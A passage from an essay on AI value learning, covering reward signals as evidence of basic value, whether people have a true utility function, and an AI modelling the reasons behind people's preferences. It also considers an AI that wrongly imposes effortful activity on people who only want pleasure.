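However, the argument rules out pursuing the *signal* for its own sake, but a hedonist doesn't have to do that. If the pleasure view is true of the player, pleasure itself has basic value, so a pill that gives her more of it gives her what she wants. If she still thinks the pleasure view is 50% likely, and the pill would give ten times the pleasure of her game, she might reasonably take it. On this account, she shouldn't count the rush as evidence for the pleasure view, but the view could still be true.

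An agent can learn what is valuable without doing any of these calculations. It can feed the signals into the temporal-difference method from earlier as noisy evidence, and the method still works if the signals are right on average. For example, an evening with a basic value of 0.6 could give a signal of 1 on some occasions and 0.2 on others, as long as the average is 0.6. With enough experience, the errors cancel out. The proof applies to agents that can keep a separate estimate for every state.

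If the signals are systematically misleading, the errors don't cancel. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signals respond to sugar. Suppose a salad is worth 1 and a cake 0.2, while the signals are 0.4 for the salad and 1 for the cake. The more meals the agent eats, the surer it will become that cake is better. A game that plays a fanfare every few minutes, whatever its players do, could similarly mislead them about what they value.

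An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule has a similar weakness. If its model of the signals is wrong, more evidence can make it confident of the wrong θ. It could allow for its signals exaggerating the value of sweet things, but it can't work out by how much from the signals alone. A signal of 1 fits a cake worth 1 with no exaggeration just as well as a cake worth 0.2 with an exaggeration of 0.8. The agent needs some other source of information. In de Font-Reaulx's own example, a person who wants a doughnut comes to want it less after reading the number of calories on the box.

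De Font-Reaulx also denies that his theory requires values to exist in the world. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his beliefs about holiness, even if nothing is holy. That seems right as psychology, but if nothing is holy, an AI trying to help Kurt, like one trying to make ghosts happy, would have a goal that refers to nothing real.

### Is there a fact for the AI to find?

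The strongest objection to treating reward as evidence came from a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier essay on the subject. When someone's reward signals are odd, he wrote, she can call this an error or accept it as part of her true values. Suppose she usually loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. She may conclude that the illness is disturbing her signals or, equally well, that she values singing-while-healthy and never valued singing as such. Both conclusions fit everything that has happened to her. Since there is no real object behind the signals, the reader saw no principled way to choose between them.

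His most serious example was the experience machine. Some people find it obvious that they care about the outside world, and the idea of the machine horrifies them. Others would happily enter it as long as they forgot having done so. The two groups might have had the same rewards all their lives, from the same games and friends. If so, an AI with a complete record of those rewards couldn't determine which group a person belongs to, and there may be no fact for it to discover.

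In the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth replied that this is normal for latent variables, and gave the temperature of an idealised gas as an example. In the usual model of such a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Even someone who knew every particle's velocity would be slightly uncertain about the temperature, and nothing else in the model could remove that uncertainty, but temperature is still useful and meaningful. He thinks the two groups might simply have different rewards. If their rewards are the same, the difference must lie in their *priors*, the assumptions with which they interpret the rewards, and those must have some physical basis in their brains.

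The comparison with a gas makes learning a utility function look easier than it is. Measuring 200 velocities leaves an uncertainty of roughly 10% about the temperature, and measuring 20,000 reduces it to about 1%. But if two hypotheses predict exactly the same rewards, a million more evenings of data won't favour either of them, and anyone who began by giving each a 50% probability will still do so.

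The second half of the reply is stronger. If people differ in how they interpret their rewards, an AI could study that difference instead of looking for more rewards. The reader conceded that people's values may determine how they interpret the data, and that this perhaps defeated his point. An AI could also observe the horror some people feel at the thought of the machine, though not in a record of ordinary evenings. As with Yudkowsky's distaste for the pill, we would still have to ask whether the horror comes from caring about the world or from squeamishness about tanks.

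Another critic doubted that people call a drug rush a fault because they have detected a fault. Some people say they love the drug. In his view, people differ in whether the thought of *themselves pursuing the drug* seems good or bad to them, and those who find it bad then describe the rush as an intrusion. Wentworth answered that this is compatible with the theory, since a person's model of the world includes herself. The drug and her pursuit of it can produce different rewards, so she can value them differently.

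Together these replies make it plausible that many people have a definite answer to find. A player who hates the thought of the pill, would refuse a treatment to remove that reaction, and gives the same reasons every time probably does value real solving. But if someone else is horrified by the machine one day, tempted the next, and equally satisfied with either account of herself, an AI that insisted on finding her true utility function would have to invent part of it.

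### Reasons as well as rankings

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should also model why people prefer what they do. As with Sotala's landowners, the reasons matter when technology changes the options. Two players may both rank the game above the pill, one because the pill wouldn't solve anything and the other because she distrusts drugs. If somebody invents a harmless headset that gives the same pleasure, only the second player is likely to buy one.

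The proposal divides a decision into three stages. In the first, *evaluate*, the person judges each option by several separate standards, such as how much fun it is or whether she would be doing it herself. In the second, *commensurate*, she tries to weigh these judgements against each other. In the third, *decide*, she makes her choice. The second stage may fail. A person choosing between a poor democracy and a rich country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A single utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

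The player might be in that position when choosing between an evening of extraordinary pleasure and an evening on the best puzzle ever made. An AI that combines her two standards into a single score will give her whichever evening scores slightly higher. If it keeps the standards separate, it can detect that she hasn't settled the question and ask her about it.

Some standards are complicated to apply. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with what people in the field already know. The biologist applies a similar standard when he asks whether he has *discovered* something, so an AI that shares it would check the old journals and find the 1974 paper. Choices alone probably don't reveal enough about such standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that language models could help, since they pick up how people use evaluative words. It adds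 that these models still have trouble reasoning with concepts that combine several others, and "solved it herself, without knowing the answer, on a level that nobody had secretly changed" is such a concept.

People's stated reasons can also be wrong. The second player may be afraid of pills but say she values real achievement because that sounds better. The AI should therefore treat her reasons as predictions of what she will choose, and test them when her options change.

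### Toil for people who want pleasure

An AI that has learned to value real activity could harm people who don't. Suppose a tired nurse plays puzzle games only to unwind. A hard level gives him 2 units of pleasure, and an easy one with a button to skip the dull parts gives him 7. An AI that assumes he holds the activity view will choose the hard level and hide the button, so he loses 5 units of pleasure every evening. It may not learn from his complaints, because on the activity view some frustration is part of a good game.

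The same mistake would be cruel with more at stake, for example if the biologist's daughter were ill and an AI withheld the cure so that he could discover it himself, as he might well want to in any other week. The AI should also help with most housework and nearly all tax returns, because few people want to do them for their own sake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that an AI which helps one person with many things follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than maximise a model of that person's preferences. A good assistant might keep quiet about the solution while the player is thinking, but would give it to her if she asked. This protects the nurse, because she can get the button just by asking for it.

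When an AI doesn't know what someone wants, it should also consider which mistakes it can undo. If it withholds a puzzle's solution, it can still reveal it later, but a player who has read the solution can't go back to not knowing it. This is a good reason to wait before giving away the solution to a puzzle, but it doesn't justify any delay in sharing a cure.
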